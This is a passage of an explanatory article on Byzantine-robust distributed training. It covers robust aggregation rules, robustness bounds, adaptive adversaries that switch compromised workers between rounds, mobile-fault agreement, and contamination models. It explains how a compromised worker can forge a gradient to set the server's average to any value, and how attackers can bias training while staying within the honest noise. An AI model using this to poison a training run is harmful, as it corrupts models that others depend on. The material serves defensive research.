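# Adversaries that choose which workers to compromise during distributed training

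## How does distributed training work, and what can one dishonest worker do to it?

Distributed training uses many machines at once to train one machine-learning model. A central machine, the server, holds the model. Other machines, the workers, use training data to compute how the model should change and send their results to the server. The server combines the results, updates the model and sends it out again. People commonly train this way because a large model needs more computing power than one machine has, or because some data cannot leave the phone or hospital that produced it.

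Distributed training depends on honest reports from workers. A faulty worker may send nonsense, and an attacker who takes over a worker can make it send whatever harms the model most. Su and Xu (2019), in *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*, consider a strong adversary that controls several workers at a time and may pick different ones as training goes on.

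### One round of training

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) trained networks to read handwritten digits, and even a small one had 1,663,370 parameters. Here d is the number of parameters and θ is the full list of them. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a data point, and training looks for a θ that makes the average loss small. The gradient of the loss is a vector of d entries, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one parameter rises. Moving θ a small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss.

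Suppose there are m workers with n data points each, so N = nm data points in total. Round t then has four steps:

1. The server sends the current parameters θₜ to every worker.
2. Worker i computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss on its own data, or on a random batch of them.
3. Each worker sends its gradient to the server.
4. The server averages the gradients and takes a step of size η against the average:

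θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (g₁ + … + gₘ)/m

McMahan and colleagues weight each gradient by the worker's share of the data, which gives a plain average when all shares are equal. In their better-known method, Federated Averaging, each worker takes several steps before it reports, which reduces communication. Systems that train on phones must also select devices for each round. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), the server might choose among devices that are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi, and it typically takes 50 to 5,000 of them per round. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) still starts from the same basic loop and changes only how the server combines the gradients.

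A worker's gradient is an estimate. The true gradient, ∇F(θ), is the average over the whole population from which the data come, and a worker with a small sample will miss it by some random amount. This random difference is honest noise, and its variance σ² is a bound on the expected squared distance:

E‖gᵢ − ∇F(θ)‖² ≤ σ²

Averaging is attractive because it reduces noise. The mean of m independent honest gradients has a variance of at most σ²/m. Each worker can also reduce the noise in its own gradient by using a batch of B data points, which divides the standard deviation by √B. Some noise always remains, so honest workers send different gradients, and the server cannot treat a difference as proof of dishonesty. Honest gradients differ even more when workers hold different kinds of data, as the users of a phone keyboard do.

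### Why the server cannot check a message

In a datacentre, all the workers may draw on one shared store of data. In federated learning, a term McMahan and colleagues introduced, each worker keeps its own data and uploads only model updates. Their examples of such data were the photos on a phone and everything its user types, including passwords. Avent and colleagues list Google's Gboard and Apple's QuickType keyboards among the products that used federated learning by 2019. They also describe organisations that want a joint model but cannot pool their records for legal or confidentiality reasons. Su and Xu give the example of patients who may be embarrassed about their drug use but still benefit from a model that predicts disease.

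This protection weakens security. The server receives a gradient of d numbers from each worker and can't verify it without repeating the computation on the worker's data, which it never receives. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if all the machines repeated each computation on a shared sample, the extra computation and communication would defeat the purpose of distributing the work. Further privacy measures can make checking harder still. Under secure aggregation, for instance, cryptography hides the individual messages and the server learns only their sum.

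Su and Xu explain why, in the setting they study, it is hard for the server to stop attacks by rejecting messages that look odd. A single worker often holds far fewer data points than the model has parameters (n much smaller than d), so an honest gradient can be far from the true gradient, and statistical error is difficult to tell from an attack. The server's operator also has little administrative power over machines that belong to other people.

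Computer scientists call a machine Byzantine if it may send any message. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, in which loyal generals must agree on a plan although some of their fellow generals are traitors. The definition covers crashes, broken hardware and bad connections as well as malice. It is deliberately pessimistic because a method that withstands arbitrary messages also withstands every particular fault. Most papers also assume that Byzantine workers can see the honest messages and coordinate their own. Below, q is the number of Byzantine workers in a round, and δ = q/m is their share of all m workers.

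### What one dishonest worker can do

Suppose five workers train a model with a single parameter, so each gradient is one number. When all five are honest, they send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Now suppose the first worker sends a different number while the other four send the same values as before.

| Message from the first worker | Mean of the five | Median of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
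| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 20.84 | 1.1 |
| −54.2 | −10 | 1.0 |

The first worker can set the mean to any value U. The other four messages add up to 4.2, so sending 5U − 4.2 makes the mean exactly U. If the worker chooses U = −10, the server steps in the wrong direction, ten times as far as it should.

Blanchard and colleagues prove the general version. Let the server combine the messages with any fixed non-zero weights λ₁, …, λₘ. If the last worker is Byzantine and knows what the others send, it can force the result to be any vector U by sending

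gₘ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₘ₋₁gₘ₋₁)/λₘ

A weight of zero for that worker would stop the attack, but the server would first have to know which worker to exclude.

The median, by contrast, stays between 1.0 and 1.1 whatever the first worker sends. It can still move slightly, but a message of 1.3 moves it as far as a message of 100. An attacker therefore gains nothing from extreme values and may as well send something plausible. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) warn in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that such moderate messages are hard to detect and can still significantly reduce the model's performance, even when few machines send them.

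### Robust aggregation rules

A robust aggregation rule replaces the mean in step 4 with something that limits the influence of a minority. The median does this for single numbers. There is more than one way to extend the idea to vectors with d entries, and four rules recur throughout the literature:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median separately for each parameter. Entry j of the result is median([g₁]ⱼ, …, [gₘ]ⱼ).
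- The trimmed mean drops the q largest and q smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Entry j is (1/(m − 2q)) · Σ [gᵢ]ⱼ, where the sum runs over the values that remain.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages, argminᵥ Σᵢ ‖v − gᵢ‖.
- Krum selects a single message, the gᵢ with the smallest score Σⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², where the sum runs over the m − q − 2 other messages nearest to gᵢ.

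For the messages 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100, the first three rules return 1.1. Krum returns either 1.0 or 1.1, which tie for the best score.

Krum scores each message by its distance to its near neighbours only, and the rule fails without this restriction. If the server instead chose the message with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, a group of Byzantine workers could send vectors remote enough to move the centre of all the messages far from the honest ones. An accomplice could then send that centre as its own message and be selected. Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum to prevent this attack. Their original version needs 2q + 2 < m. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) showed that including one more neighbour in the score extends the rule to any q below m/2.

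These rules can cause errors even when every worker is honest. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give a skewed noise distribution whose mean is 1.5 and whose median is about 1.26. A server that estimates the mean with a median will be off by about 0.24, however many workers it uses. They also trained a model on handwritten digits, with half the examples in one class, a quarter in the next and so on. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all followed the gradients of the two most common classes, and the model failed to learn the other eight.

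### How to measure robustness

To compare rules, researchers need a common yardstick. The current one comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*; the form below, which uses the share of Byzantine workers instead of their number, follows Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*. Let δ < 1/2 and κ ≥ 0. An aggregation rule A is (δ, κ)-robust if, for any messages g₁, …, gₘ and any set S of (1 − δ)m workers,

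‖A(g₁, …, gₘ) − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖²

where the sum runs over the workers in S and ḡ is the average of their messages.

The left side is the squared error of the rule if S is the set of honest workers. The sum on the right, divided by |S|, is the spread of the honest messages around their average. The condition has to hold for every possible S because the server has no information about which workers are honest. Therefore, if the honest workers all send the same message, the rule must return that message.

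In the five-worker example, the four honest messages average 1.05 and have a variance of 0.0125. When the first worker sends 100, the median's squared error is 0.0025, or 0.2 times the variance. The mean's squared error is more than 31,000 times the variance and grows without limit as the lie grows, so the mean doesn't satisfy the condition for any finite κ.

Allouah and colleagues proved values of κ for all four rules, using the extended version in Krum's case. Their formulas are shorter when written in terms of r = q/(m − 2q), which equals δ/(1 − 2δ).

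| Rule | Proven κ | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.84 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 5.06 | 36 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 5.06 | 36 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 6.75 | 18 |
| Lower limit for any rule | r | 0.125 | 2 |

A smaller κ is a better guarantee, but these values are upper bounds, so a rule may do better than its bound. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define the smallest valid κ for each rule and show that some bounds previously thought to be tight are loose. They lower Krum's factor of 6 to about 5.83. They also give the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. MultiKrum, a variant that practitioners tend to prefer, averages several of the messages with the lowest Krum scores. When it averages m − q messages and a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, their formula gives a guaranteed κ of about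 2.6, compared with 6.6 for Krum. At δ = 0.4 the two guarantees are almost the same.

As attackers become rarer, the trimmed mean's κ falls towards zero along with δ, but for the two medians and Krum it never drops below 1/3 as long as there is at least one Byzantine worker. If half the honest workers send −1 and half send +1, their average is 0, but one Byzantine worker that sends +1 creates a majority, and all three rules return +1. Allouah and colleagues fix this with a preliminary step called nearest neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each message with the average of the m − q messages closest to it, including itself. If κ is the rule's original value, the new value is at most 8q/(m − q) times (κ + 1), a bound that shrinks with the share of attackers.

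### Why the honest workers must be a majority

No rule can satisfy the condition once half the workers are Byzantine. Suppose two of four workers send 0 and the other two send 1. Whichever pair is honest, its members agree exactly, so the rule must return 0 if the first pair is honest and 1 if the second is. The messages are the same in both cases, so no rule can get both right.

An honest majority removes the contradiction but leaves some error. Suppose four of five workers send 0, the fifth sends 1, and at most one is Byzantine. The four zeros might be the honest messages, so the rule has to return 0. But if the Byzantine worker is one of those that sent 0, the honest messages are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with average 1/4 and variance 3/16. The squared error is then 1/16, or a third of the variance, and that ratio is exactly the lower limit r for q = 1 and m = 5. A cleverer rule would not help, because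 the server cannot tell whether the worker that sent 1 is honest.

The damage in any one round therefore scales with the noise in honest gradients. With a good rule, for which κ is of the same order as δ, the typical error is of order σ√δ. Dorfman and colleagues describe how Byzantine workers can introduce a bias of about this size by keeping their messages within the range of the honest noise, so that the server cannot distinguish the bias from chance. If a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, √δ is about 0.32, so the bias is of the order of a third of the noise in a single honest gradient.

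That may be tolerable in one round, but the (δ, κ) condition bounds the error of only a single round. Avent and colleagues estimate that training a model across phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that when a method uses only the current round's messages, attackers can coordinate small errors across rounds and keep the model from ever reaching the optimum.

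## What is an adaptive system adversary allowed to do?

How far attackers can push a model over many rounds depends on what they know and which workers they can reach. A threat model lists the attackers' powers and limits, and a training method's guarantee holds only against attackers who stay within those limits. Su and Xu assume a single attacker, the system adversary, which takes control of workers by reprogramming them. The main idea, that the attacker can control a different set of workers in each round, appeared slightly earlier in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017).

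### The adversary's powers

Let Bₜ be the set of Byzantine workers in round t. These workers can send any message, while the others send honest gradients. The adversary can choose Bₜ again in every round, as long as it contains at most q of the m workers. With m = 100 and q = 10, the adversary could control workers 1 to 10 in round 1, workers 11 to 20 in round 2, and so on. After ten rounds it would have controlled every worker once, even though 90 of the 100 workers sent honest gradients in each round.

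Most research assumes a fixed compromised set, with Bₜ the same throughout training. A moving compromised set is a greater threat only if the adversary uses more than q different workers over the whole run. If it moved among the same ten workers, an analyst could count those ten as Byzantine throughout, because a Byzantine worker can behave honestly in any round. In the example above, the analyst would have to count all 100 workers as Byzantine, and no method could then give a guarantee.

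The adversary also has complete knowledge of the system, which according to Su and Xu includes the number of workers, all N data points, the programs the workers and the server run, and the random bits the server generates. The random bits matter because a server might otherwise defend itself by averaging a secret random subset of the messages. Chen and colleagues explain that this defense fails against an adversary that knows both the subset and the honest gradients. A single Byzantine worker in the subset can move its average anywhere, and if 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine, a random subset of 10 includes at least one of them about two-thirds of the time.

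Knowing the data lets the adversary plan ahead. In Su and Xu's method, an honest worker uses all n of its data points in every round, so its gradient depends only on θₜ and data the adversary already knows. The adversary can therefore simulate the rest of the training run, except for any random bits the server has yet to draw, and predict how a false gradient sent in round 3 would affect the model in round 30.

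Byzantine workers can collude because one adversary controls them all. They can also stay silent, but this gains them nothing. Rounds are synchronous, so the server waits for every worker's message and can identify any worker that sends none as faulty. It then replaces the missing message with a value the adversary could have sent anyway. Chen and colleagues let the server use an arbitrary value, and Blanchard and colleagues use a vector of zeros.

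The last clause of the model favours the defender, because a worker becomes normal as soon as the adversary releases it. For example, if the adversary controls worker 7 in round 4 and releases it before round 5, worker 7 sends the true gradient of its own data in round 5.

### The adversary's limits

The adversary can read the server's program but cannot change it or the model that the server sends out. Most of the literature shares this assumption. Blanchard and colleagues add that standard replication techniques could protect the server. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) replicates the server across several machines and requires at least 3k + 1 of them to tolerate k Byzantine ones. An example in the paper has four servers, one of them Byzantine, and seven workers, three of them Byzantine.

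The adversary can control at most q workers in any one round. Su and Xu assume that the server knows q but not which workers the adversary has chosen. Common aggregation rules, including the trimmed mean and Krum, need such a bound. Su and Xu call the assumption standard but say that a method without it would be highly desirable. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating q from statistics on past system failures. That is reasonable for broken hardware, but past failures are a poor guide to how many workers a new attacker could compromise.

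Chen and colleagues also do not allow the adversary to alter the data stored on a worker, although a Byzantine worker can lie to the server about its data. Without this limit, a released worker might follow its program correctly and still send a harmful gradient.

### What to send, whom to control and when to act

Depending on the paper, an "adaptive" adversary may be able to adjust its messages to what it has seen, change which workers it controls, or wait for a favourable round to attack. A defence against one of these abilities may be useless against another.

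Most commonly, an adaptive adversary may choose what its compromised workers send as training progresses. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz and colleagues) describes an adaptive attacker as one that changes its data or its updates during training, and notes that this generally matters only if a client takes part more than once. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) lets each false message depend on every message so far, including those of the current round.

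Far fewer papers let the attacker change which workers it controls. Allen-Zhu and colleagues fix the set of honest workers in advance, and their method permanently removes any worker it labels as bad. Karimireddy and colleagues call their Byzantine workers omniscient but assume that the set "remains fixed throughout the optimization process". *ProDiGy* (2025) claims to use the strongest adversarial model, meaning full knowledge and collusion, but divides the clients into honest and Byzantine only once. Dorfman and colleagues observed in 2024 that the vast majority of research on Byzantine-robust learning kept the identities of Byzantine workers fixed. They knew of only two papers that let these identities change, both about servers that sample different workers in each round. Their count omits Chen, Su and Xu, who had stated the more general assumption seven years earlier.

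Karimireddy and colleagues argue for fixing the set of Byzantine workers because their lower bound on the error of memoryless methods applies to every method if different workers can be Byzantine in each round. No method can then converge to the exact optimum, and Su and Xu instead guarantee a small remaining error. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that a Byzantine worker might pretend to be someone else, but say that registering all participants in advance can prevent this. Registration stops one attacker from posing as many workers, but it would not stop an attacker from breaking into one registered machine after another, which is the danger that concerns Su and Xu.

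A recent exception is *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), which allows an arbitrary and unknown subset of clients to be malicious in each round. A robust aggregation rule, which uses only the clients' messages, needs an honest majority. This method needs only one honest client per round because the server can also score every update with its own loss function.

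An attacker with a fixed set of workers can also gain by choosing when they participate. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) studies networks in which workers participate intermittently, such as those that rely on satellite links. The paper's attacker can keep its workers inactive when honest ones dominate and activate them when few others are present. Suppose 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine and take part in every round, while each honest worker takes part in one round in ten. An average round then has ten Byzantine workers and nine honest ones.

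Su and Xu's adversary has all three freedoms, but it gains less from choosing when to attack. All m workers report in every round, so waiting never raises the adversary's share of the messages above q/m.

### Faults that move like a virus

Researchers in distributed computing had studied the moving set for decades before anyone applied it to machine learning. Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, compared faults to a virus or worm spreading through a network. Their adversary infects machines at a certain rate each round, and defenders detect infections at the same rate. Only a constant fraction of the machines is infected at any moment, but over time the infection may reach all of them. They showed that computations can survive this if the machines do enough redundant work.

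Later research concentrated on agreement, also known as the Byzantine generals problem. There is no server, so each machine, which this literature calls a process, sends messages to all the others, and the honest processes must settle on a common value. Papers in the field model the adversary as a group of malicious agents that move from process to process. Here m is the number of processes and q is the number of agents, though the papers usually write n for the first and f or t for the second.

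In *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* (Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2016), a process is faulty while an agent occupies it, cured in the round after the agent leaves, and correct otherwise. The word "cured" is a little misleading, because the agent may have overwritten everything the process had stored except its program, which sits in memory that the agent cannot alter.

Suppose a network of sensors is trying to agree on a temperature. An agent occupies one sensor in round 4, replaces its stored estimate of 20 degrees with 90, and moves on. What the sensor does in round 5 depends on the model:

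- In Juan Garay's model, from 1994, the sensor knows that an agent has just left. It stays silent for a round and so avoids spreading the false value.
- In the model of Bonnet, Défago and colleagues (2014), in *Tight Bound on Mobile Byzantine Agreement*, the sensor doesn't know. It follows its program and sends 90 to everyone.
- In the model of Sasaki and colleagues, the sensor doesn't know either, and the agent has also left prepared messages in its outgoing queue. The sensor may send 90 to some of the others and −40 to the rest.
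- In the model of Buhrman and colleagues, agents can move only along with messages, as a virus might. An agent leaves the sensor just after the sensor has sent its messages for the round, so the sensor can receive the other sensors' values and repair its estimate before it sends again.

Bonnet and colleagues designed their model as a compromise. They saw no justification for Garay's assumption that a process can instantly and accurately detect that an agent has left. They also thought Sasaki and colleagues gave the adversary too much power, since one agent could control the messages of two processes at once.

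### How many processes does agreement need?

These differences change how many processes the network needs. Bonomi and colleagues calculated these numbers for approximate agreement, in which each process starts with a real number and the honest processes must end up within a small distance ε of each other. Their final values must also lie within the range of the honest starting values. The usual algorithms resemble the trimmed mean. In each round, every process collects the others' values, discards some extreme ones and averages some or all of the rest.

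Bonomi and colleagues start from an older result about networks with several types of fault. A benign fault is obvious to everyone, as when a process sends nothing. A symmetric fault sends the same false value to every process. An asymmetric fault can send different values to different processes. With b benign, s symmetric and a asymmetric faults, the algorithms work if

m > 3a + 2s + b

The coefficients follow from how trimming works. Each process ignores the b missing messages, which leaves m − b values. At most a + s of these are false, so the process drops the a + s lowest and the a + s highest, and the remaining m − b − 2a − 2s values all lie within the honest range. Two honest processes can receive different values only from the a asymmetric faults. If more than a values survive the trimming, the two processes' lists must therefore share at least one value, which draws their averages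 together. The condition m − b − 2a − 2s > a rearranges to the formula above.

Applying the formula to moving faults only requires counting the occupied and cured processes. The q processes that agents occupy are always asymmetric faults. In the first three models, up to q more processes are cured, because at most q agents can have moved since the previous round. A cured process stays cured for only one round, since it then computes a new estimate from the values the others send.

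| Model | A cured process counts as | Condition | Fewest processes for q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhrman | none are left when processes send | m > 3q | 31 |
| Garay | a benign fault | m > 3q + q = 4q | 41 |
| Bonnet | a symmetric fault | m > 3q + 2q = 5q | 51 |
| Sasaki | an asymmetric fault | m > 3(q + q) = 6q | 61 |

If the faulty set were fixed, 31 processes would be enough to tolerate ten faults. Mobility can nearly double the number required, even though the adversary never occupies more than ten processes at a time. The whole increase comes from the effects that agents leave on processes they no longer occupy.

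Bonomi and colleagues also prove that their algorithms cannot work with fewer processes. One example in Garay's model has four processes and one agent. The agent occupies process A, process B is cured and silent, and C and D are correct. C holds 0 and D holds 1. A sends 0 to C and 1 to D.

C now has two 0s and a 1. It would have the same values if C and D both held 0 and A had sent a 1, and it would then have to choose 0 to stay within the honest range. It therefore has to choose 0 here too. By the same reasoning, D, which has two 1s and a 0, must choose 1, so C and D end the round as far apart as they began.

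This proof covers only processes that decide using the current round alone. Tseng (2017), in *An Improved Approximate Consensus Algorithm in the Presence of Mobile Faults*, gives processes some memory, and his algorithm works with ⌈7q/2⌉ + 1 processes in Garay's model, or 36 for q = 10. It also depends on Garay's assumption that a cured process knows it was compromised. Such a process stays silent in Bonomi and colleagues' algorithm, while in Tseng's it also warns the others about the past.

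The method works in pairs of rounds. In the first round, every process sends its value, and each recipient records what it received from whom. In the second round, the processes exchange these records. If an agent has left a process between the two rounds, that process sends an empty record, which Tseng calls a confession, and the others ignore the value it sent in the first round. A process accepts a value u from process j only if j has not confessed and at least m − q processes either confess or report that j sent them u. It then trims the accepted values. If many values are missing, it trims fewer than usual, because fewer false ones can remain.

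Some false values still get through, because an agent that arrives at a process in the second round can send different records to different recipients and so support different values. This is why Tseng needs more than 3q + 1 processes. He proves that the number is the best possible for a family of algorithms that remember the previous round but not the whole history. The method would not work in Bonnet's or Sasaki's model, where a cured process does not know that it was compromised and so cannot report it.

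### Why training is an easier case

Training with a trusted server avoids both problems that make mobile agreement difficult. The first is that a faulty process can send different messages to different processes. In training, each worker sends one message, and only to the server, so it cannot do this. A false message to the server behaves like a symmetric fault, and with s = q and no other faults the formula gives m > 2q. Every robust aggregation rule already needs this honest majority. Chen and colleagues come close to this limit with a method that tolerates a moving set of compromised workers as long as m is at least 2(1 + ε)q, where ε can be any small positive number.

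*Mobile Byzantine Agreement in a Trusted World*, by Pan and Potop-Butucaru, shows that agreement needs fewer processes when they cannot send conflicting messages undetected. It gives each process a tamper-proof counter that attaches a unique number and an unforgeable certificate to every message. This lowers the minimum from 4q + 1 to 3q + 1 processes in Garay's model, and from 3q + 1 to 2q + 1 in Buhrman's, where an honest majority is enough because the adversary also leaves nothing harmful behind when it moves.

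Training, at least in its simplest form, also avoids the problem of corrupted state left behind in a released worker. In an agreement algorithm, a process carries its estimate from one round to the next, and an agent can corrupt it. In plain gradient descent, the server carries the estimate, θₜ, and sends every worker a fresh copy. A released worker needs only this copy, its program and its data to compute an honest gradient, so if its program and data are intact, it recovers instantly, as Su and Xu assume.

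The adversary would be stronger if workers stayed harmful after it released them. Suppose each worker kept sending bad messages for r rounds after its release, perhaps because the adversary had filled its outgoing queue. By moving to new workers every round, the adversary could cause (r + 1)q bad messages in a single round, so the server would need m > 2(r + 1)q. Even r = 1 would require more than 4q workers. With 100 workers and q = 10, a four-round delay would eliminate the honest majority.

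Corrupted data would be worse, because a worker cannot recover its data from the server. If an adversary altered the data of ten new workers in each round, half of the 100 workers would have corrupted data after five rounds, and the adversary would keep its influence even if it then left. Chen and colleagues ban altering data, but their method still works if the adversary corrupts the data of at most q different workers over the whole run. The adversary can still switch freely between workers when it only sends false messages.

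A worker's program can also remain corrupted after the adversary leaves. Su and Xu's adversary reprograms the workers it controls, so they can recover instantly only if something restores the original program. Bonnet and colleagues make this explicit by assuming that every process keeps its program in secure, read-only memory. The training method can also preserve corrupted values. Some defences have each worker report a running average of its gradients, and Dorfman and colleagues point out that an honest worker's average may still contain values from when it was Byzantine.

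## How does this differ from corrupting a dataset once?

In each round of training, the server has to estimate an average from messages, some of which are false. Statisticians have studied a similar problem since the 1960s in the field of robust statistics. Someone collects a sample, an adversary corrupts part of it, and an algorithm has to use it to estimate a mean, test a hypothesis or learn a model. Methods from this field are useful in training, and Su and Xu use one to combine the gradients in every round. However, the field's theorems mostly concern a single sample that is corrupted once.

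### Three ways to corrupt a sample

Suppose N data points come independently from a distribution D, and the adversary can corrupt a share δ of them. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, define three versions of the adversary, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- Huber contamination: the adversary picks a distribution E of false points. Each data point then comes from D with probability 1 − δ and from E with probability δ, independently of the others.
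- Oblivious contamination: before the sample exists, the adversary picks δN positions in it and the values to put there. It can coordinate the false values with one another but not with the good points.
- Strong contamination: the adversary sees all N points and then picks which δN of them to replace, and with what.

In each case the adversary may know D and the algorithm. The cases differ in whether the adversary must commit before it sees the sample and in how freely it can coordinate the false points.

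Suppose someone flips a fair coin 100 times, and an adversary with δ = 0.1 wants the coin to look biased towards heads. Under oblivious contamination, the adversary chooses ten flips in advance and turns them into heads. About five of them would have been heads anyway, so the sample has 55 heads on average. Huber contamination gives the same average, although the number of false flips varies. Under strong contamination, the adversary finds ten tails and turns them into heads, which raises the average to 60.

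Not every paper defines "oblivious" this way. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2026) let the oblivious adversary replace D with any distribution that changes the probability of every event by at most δ. The algorithm then receives N independent points from the new distribution. This adversary can swap the fair coin for one that lands heads 60% of the time, so it also gets 60 heads on average without seeing any flips. The stronger adversary's gain in the coin example therefore comes from removing only tails, which does not require seeing the sample.

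### What "adaptive" means in robust statistics

In strong contamination, statisticians call the adversary adaptive because it sees the sample before it acts. Someone who reads 100 medical records and falsifies ten of them before training starts is adaptive in this sense. But this adversary acts only once and never sees how the algorithm responds. Su and Xu's adversary sees how the model changed after round 3 and uses that to choose which workers to compromise and what messages they send in round 4.

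Malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, is one of the models that lie between oblivious and strong contamination. Data points arrive one at a time, and with probability δ the adversary supplies the next point, knowing all the earlier ones but none of the later ones. As in training, the adversary acts repeatedly, but the learner outputs nothing along the way, so the adversary can react only to the data.

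### What is it worth to see the sample?

If seeing the sample helps an adversary a great deal, keeping data secret is a good defence. Blanc and Valiant prove that secrecy adds only limited protection when the defender can collect more data. They start with any algorithm that takes N points and works against an oblivious adversary, and convert it as follows:

1. Collect a larger sample of M points.
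2. Let the adversary see all M points and corrupt a share δ of them.
3. Draw N of the M points at random and run the original algorithm on those alone.

Consider any yes-or-no test of the algorithm's output. The adversary that sees the large sample can make the output pass with some maximum probability, and the oblivious adversary facing the original algorithm has a maximum of its own. The two differ by at most ε if M is of the order

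N⁴ (ln b)²/ε⁴

where b is the number of values that a point can have once the adversary has dealt with it. If the adversary can only delete points, for example, b is 2, because each point either stays or goes.

The random draw helps because the adversary has to corrupt the large sample without knowing which points the algorithm will use. The proof still has to handle corruptions that make the points depend on each other. Blanc and Valiant give an example with random bits and δ = 1/2, in which the adversary looks at the M bits and changes the less common value to the more common one, so that all the bits are equal. Two points drawn from this sample are 00 half the time and 11 half the time. No single oblivious corruption has this effect, because it would leave the points independent, and half of the pairs would be mixed if 0 and 1 were equally likely.

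An oblivious adversary that first flips a coin and then chooses "all zeros" or "all ones" can produce exactly the same pairs. Blanc and Valiant prove that a random choice among oblivious corruptions can always approximately imitate the stronger adversary. They condition on the values of a few corrupted points and show that small groups of the other points are then almost independent of one another. At least one oblivious corruption in the mixture must do as well as the average, so the oblivious adversary can use that one.

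This result shows what is possible in principle, but the required samples are enormous. With N = 100 and ε = 0.1, N⁴/ε⁴ is a trillion. The method also needs a random draw that the adversary cannot predict, so it cannot be used against Su and Xu's adversary.

### Tasks where seeing the sample matters

Some increase in the sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant demonstrate this with a task in which data are drawn uniformly from an unknown subset of k possible values. The algorithm has to estimate the subset's size to within a constant factor, while the adversary can delete half of the sample. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs about √k samples against an oblivious adversary and about k against one that sees the sample. For a million possible values, that is roughly a thousand samples compared with a million.

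The algorithm looks for repeated values, which are more common when the subset is small. Suppose there are 3,000 draws and the adversary deletes half. If the subset contains all 1,000,000 values, the remaining 1,500 draws include one or two matching pairs on average. If the subset contains only 10,000 values, an oblivious adversary cannot reduce the average below about 112 pairs. The adversary can make some values rarer, but this makes the others more common, which produces even more repeats.

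An adversary that sees the sample can delete the repeats. A sample of 3,000 draws from 10,000 values contains about 2,600 distinct values, so the adversary can leave 1,500 that are all different. If the 10,000 values are scattered at random among the million, the algorithm receives the same kind of list in both cases and cannot tell them apart.

Canonne and colleagues found a gap in a much more standard problem, Gaussian mean testing. The data are vectors with d entries. They come either from a standard Gaussian distribution centred at the origin or from one whose centre is at least a distance α away, and the algorithm has to decide which. Without corruption it needs about √d/α² samples. Up to logarithmic factors, the number it needs against each adversary is:

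- Strong contamination: max(√d/α², dδ²/α⁴)
- Oblivious contamination: max(√d/α², dδ³/α⁴, min(d^(2/3)δ^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dδ/α²))

With d = 1,000,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, these formulas give 100,000 samples without corruption, about 215,000 under oblivious contamination and 1,000,000 under strong contamination, ignoring constants and logarithms. When d is much larger, the gap between oblivious and strong contamination grows to a factor of 1/δ, or 100 in this example. Canonne and colleagues show that strong contamination requires just as many samples even if the adversary can only add points. The gap therefore comes from the adversary seeing the sample, unlike the extra heads in the coin example.

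These findings are consistent with Blanc and Valiant's equivalence, which allows for a polynomial increase in sample size. But Blanc and Valiant mention later work that found a task over infinitely many possible values where no finite increase is enough. Canonne and colleagues, however, give evidence that the gap in mean testing disappears if the algorithm has to run in a reasonable time. They found a fast test that achieves the strong-contamination figure and prove that a broad class of fast algorithms can't do better even under Huber contamination.

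*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) instead measures the advantage of seeing the sample by how much extra corruption it is worth. The algorithm must decide which of two known distributions produced the data. Up to constant factors, it needs at least as many samples against an adversary that sees the sample and corrupts 10% of it as against an oblivious one that corrupts 9.9%, and at most as many as against an oblivious one that corrupts 10.1%. The 1% relative margin is arbitrary, but the constants depend on it.

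Despite this apparent similarity between the two adversaries, the number of samples needed can be extremely sensitive to δ. For some pairs of distributions, a change in δ that is negligible relative to δ increases that number by a polynomial factor. Vallinayagam and colleagues also show that a test designed for slightly too little corruption may have two error probabilities that add up to nearly 1, as they would for a coin toss. This matters for any defender who has to guess δ, and Su and Xu's server similarly needs a bound on q.

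Of these tasks, estimating a mean is the most relevant to training, because the server does it in each round. Canonne and colleagues note that estimating a Gaussian mean to within α takes about d/α² samples whether or not the adversary sees the data. Seeing the honest gradients is therefore unlikely to be the system adversary's main advantage in a single round. Being able to act again after the model has changed is a greater advantage.

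### One corruption compared with many rounds

| | Huber | Oblivious | Strong | System adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
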